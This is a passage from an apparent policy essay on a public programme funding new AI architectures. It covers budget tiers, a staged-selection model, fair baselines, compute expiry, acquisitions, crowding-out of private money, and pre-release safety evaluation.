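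| Scaling studies | 20 at £1 million | £20 million | A scaling study, one 7-billion-parameter run to compare with Olmo 3, and about £460,000 for staff |
| Large runs | 4 at £15 million | £60 million | A new design and a matching transformer, each with 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, and £3 million for staff |
| Independent evaluation | | £10 million | Shared comparison models, repeat runs and permanent staff |

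Each of the two models in a large run would use about 12 times as much compute as the 7-billion-parameter example. The run would settle the comparison at a size where Olmo Hybrid's scaling study was too imprecise to do so.

A simple model shows how the levels depend on each other. Suppose that one design in 20 is good enough to beat the transformer in a fair scaling study, and that 70% of these good designs pass a small test, as do 7% of the others. Suppose also that half of the designs that win a scaling study keep their lead in a large run. Of the 200 designs given small tests, ten are good. Seven of those pass, along with 13 of the others. All 20 then get scaling studies, which identify the seven good designs. Four of the seven get a large run, and two keep their lead.

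These percentages are assumptions, though the one for the second step is at least plausible, because a third of the proposals that passed the small tests of Peng and colleagues succeeded in the full run. The table shows the average effect of moving money.

| Change to the budget | Tests, studies and large runs | Good designs confirmed by a study | Successful large runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200, 20, 4 | 7 | 2.0 |
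| One large run pays for more tests | 500, 20, 3 | 7 | 1.5 |
| One large run pays for more tests and more studies | 300, 30, 3 | 10 | 1.5 |
| Fifteen studies pay for another large run | 200, 5, 5 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| All the tests pay for more studies | 0, 30, 4 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Evaluation and five studies pay for another large run | 200, 15, 5 | 5 | 2.2, or 1.7 with unfair comparisons |

Adding 300 small tests achieves nothing if the number of scaling studies stays the same, because the programme can't study the extra promising designs at larger scale. Cutting the studies is worse, since the programme then has money for large runs but few designs that justify one. Paying for more tests and studies together confirms three more designs but means giving up a large run. That could be worthwhile if companies are willing to pay for the large runs, as they did with the DeltaNet family.

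Removing the independent evaluation seems to improve the result, but only if every team compares its design fairly. If a quarter of the bad designs in the studies look successful because their teams compared them with weak transformers, some of the large runs go to the wrong designs and the average falls to 1.7 successes. The evaluators could prevent this by training good transformers once at each size, on fixed data, and giving them to every team. They should have no other role. According to SPRIND's *Next Frontier AI* (2026), its jurors also advise the teams whose progress they judge. This advice can help the teams, but giving it makes the jury less independent.

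The result depends most on how many good ideas exist. If only one design in 100 can beat the transformer, the programme confirms one or two and averages 0.7 successful large runs. Two or three of the £15 million awards would have no suitable candidate. The funder should be allowed to leave that money unspent or carry it over, because a spending deadline would push it to fund expensive runs of weak designs.

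### Signs that a programme is going wrong

Some awards are too small to answer the question they fund, such as a cloud grant that pays for one training run but not for a comparison run. Small awards can still serve other purposes. Before its main Challenge, SPRIND ran a competition that offered each team up to €200,000 and then up to €300,000. SPRIND's *Next Frontier AI Concepts* explains that this was partly to keep promising teams together until the larger awards opened. An award of €300,000 would cover only half of a training run for a 7-billion-parameter model, so it would be a mistake to expect proof at that size.

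It is harder to notice when a team has made its design look better by tuning the baseline transformer less. OpenAI's *Parameter Golf* contest limits this by giving everyone the same starting code and data, and ten minutes on eight H100s to train a model that fits in 16 megabytes, including its code. One run costs about $4 at the late-November price, so many people can check the results. But the best design under these limits may not be the best at a billion parameters, so a public programme would need similar rules for larger models.

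Computing awards can expire before a laboratory is ready to use them. Suppose a team has three million GPU-hours for 18 months and spends the first four months hiring. If unused hours lapse each month, the team loses about 670,000 of them, almost enough for three runs of the 7-billion-parameter example. A burst of hurried jobs near the end of the award is a warning sign. The funder can avoid this problem by starting the award period when the key engineers arrive, or by letting teams carry hours forward.

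Applicants may present incremental work as a new architecture. SPRIND tried to prevent this by excluding copies of existing models, small efficiency gains and ordinary AI agents. Readers can still tell little from a label such as "world model" about what is new. Teams should therefore name the component they changed and retrain the model without that change. If the gain remains, it came from better data or training. The Kimi K3 announcement would not meet this standard because it credited several improvements together.

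A company may also buy a team before the team publishes its results. The Next Web notes that American companies bought European AI companies such as DeepMind and Silo AI. SAP's purchase of Prior Labs shows that European companies buy specialist teams too. None of these sales proves that publicly funded results disappeared. But SPRIND's right to demand licences probably wouldn't help if a buyer used a design in its own products and published nothing. A duty to publish should therefore bind any new owner, and the funder should hold a copy of the test results from each stage.

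### Objections to public funding

Neither programme relies on officials alone to pick winners, which many people doubt they can do. SPRIND's jury includes the technology chief of SAP and the head of an AI start-up, and Raia Hadsell, a Google DeepMind vice president, chaired the panel for the British laboratories. Such experts know which ideas companies have already tried, but their employers may gain from their choices. Funding many designs and eliminating most of them through fair tests, as in the £100 million budget, protects better against poor or biased choices.

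A prize spares the funder from choosing in advance which projects to back. APA-OTS's *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026) reports that the researcher Yi-Chia Chen and an Austrian nonprofit beat 3,542 other teams in a contest based on abstract visual puzzles. They also came second in another category, and won $442,500 in total. The organisers got thousands of attempts for a modest sum because the entrants paid their own costs. Few university groups could spend $0.7 million on a training run in the hope of winning it back, so prizes are better suited to the first, cheap tests of an architecture.

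The sums are small by industry standards, as OpenAI may spend about £100 million on R&D computing in a day and a half. That amount would not pay for a leading commercial model, but it doesn't have to, because companies have scaled up designs such as Mamba that began with cheap academic experiments. A government that wants a frontier model needs a different kind of programme, with far more money than a search for new designs. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) argues that mid-sized economies could build such a model if they pooled their computing.

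The objection that public money may replace private money is harder to answer. SPRIND itself points out that three European companies recently raised very large early rounds, including $650 million for Recursive Superintelligence in London. If investors will pay for such work, some of SPRIND's teams might have found the money elsewhere. If that were true of 40% of a £100 million programme, only £60 million would support additional research. The funder can estimate the real share by tracking applicants who narrowly missed selection. If most of them raise similar amounts and do the same work, the programme adds little. The risk is lower for open university research and shared software, which give investors less to own.

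Faster research on AI capabilities may also increase the danger from AI. A more efficient architecture would lower costs for everyone, including people who want to misuse AI. Public experiments are modest in size, but this only partly limits the danger, because a company could repeat a successful design with hundreds of times as much computing. UKRI asked applicants to discuss ethical problems and unintended consequences in up to 500 words. None of the four judging criteria that SPRIND presented to applicants in May 2026 concerns safety.

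Some architecture research could make AI safer, for example by producing models whose reasoning is easier to check. But a new design may instead defeat the monitoring methods that work on transformers, so a funder can't assume the research will improve safety. The evaluation team should test each design for dangerous abilities before a large training run and again before anyone releases the model's parameters. It also needs the authority to delay the run or the release, because no one can recall parameters once they are public.
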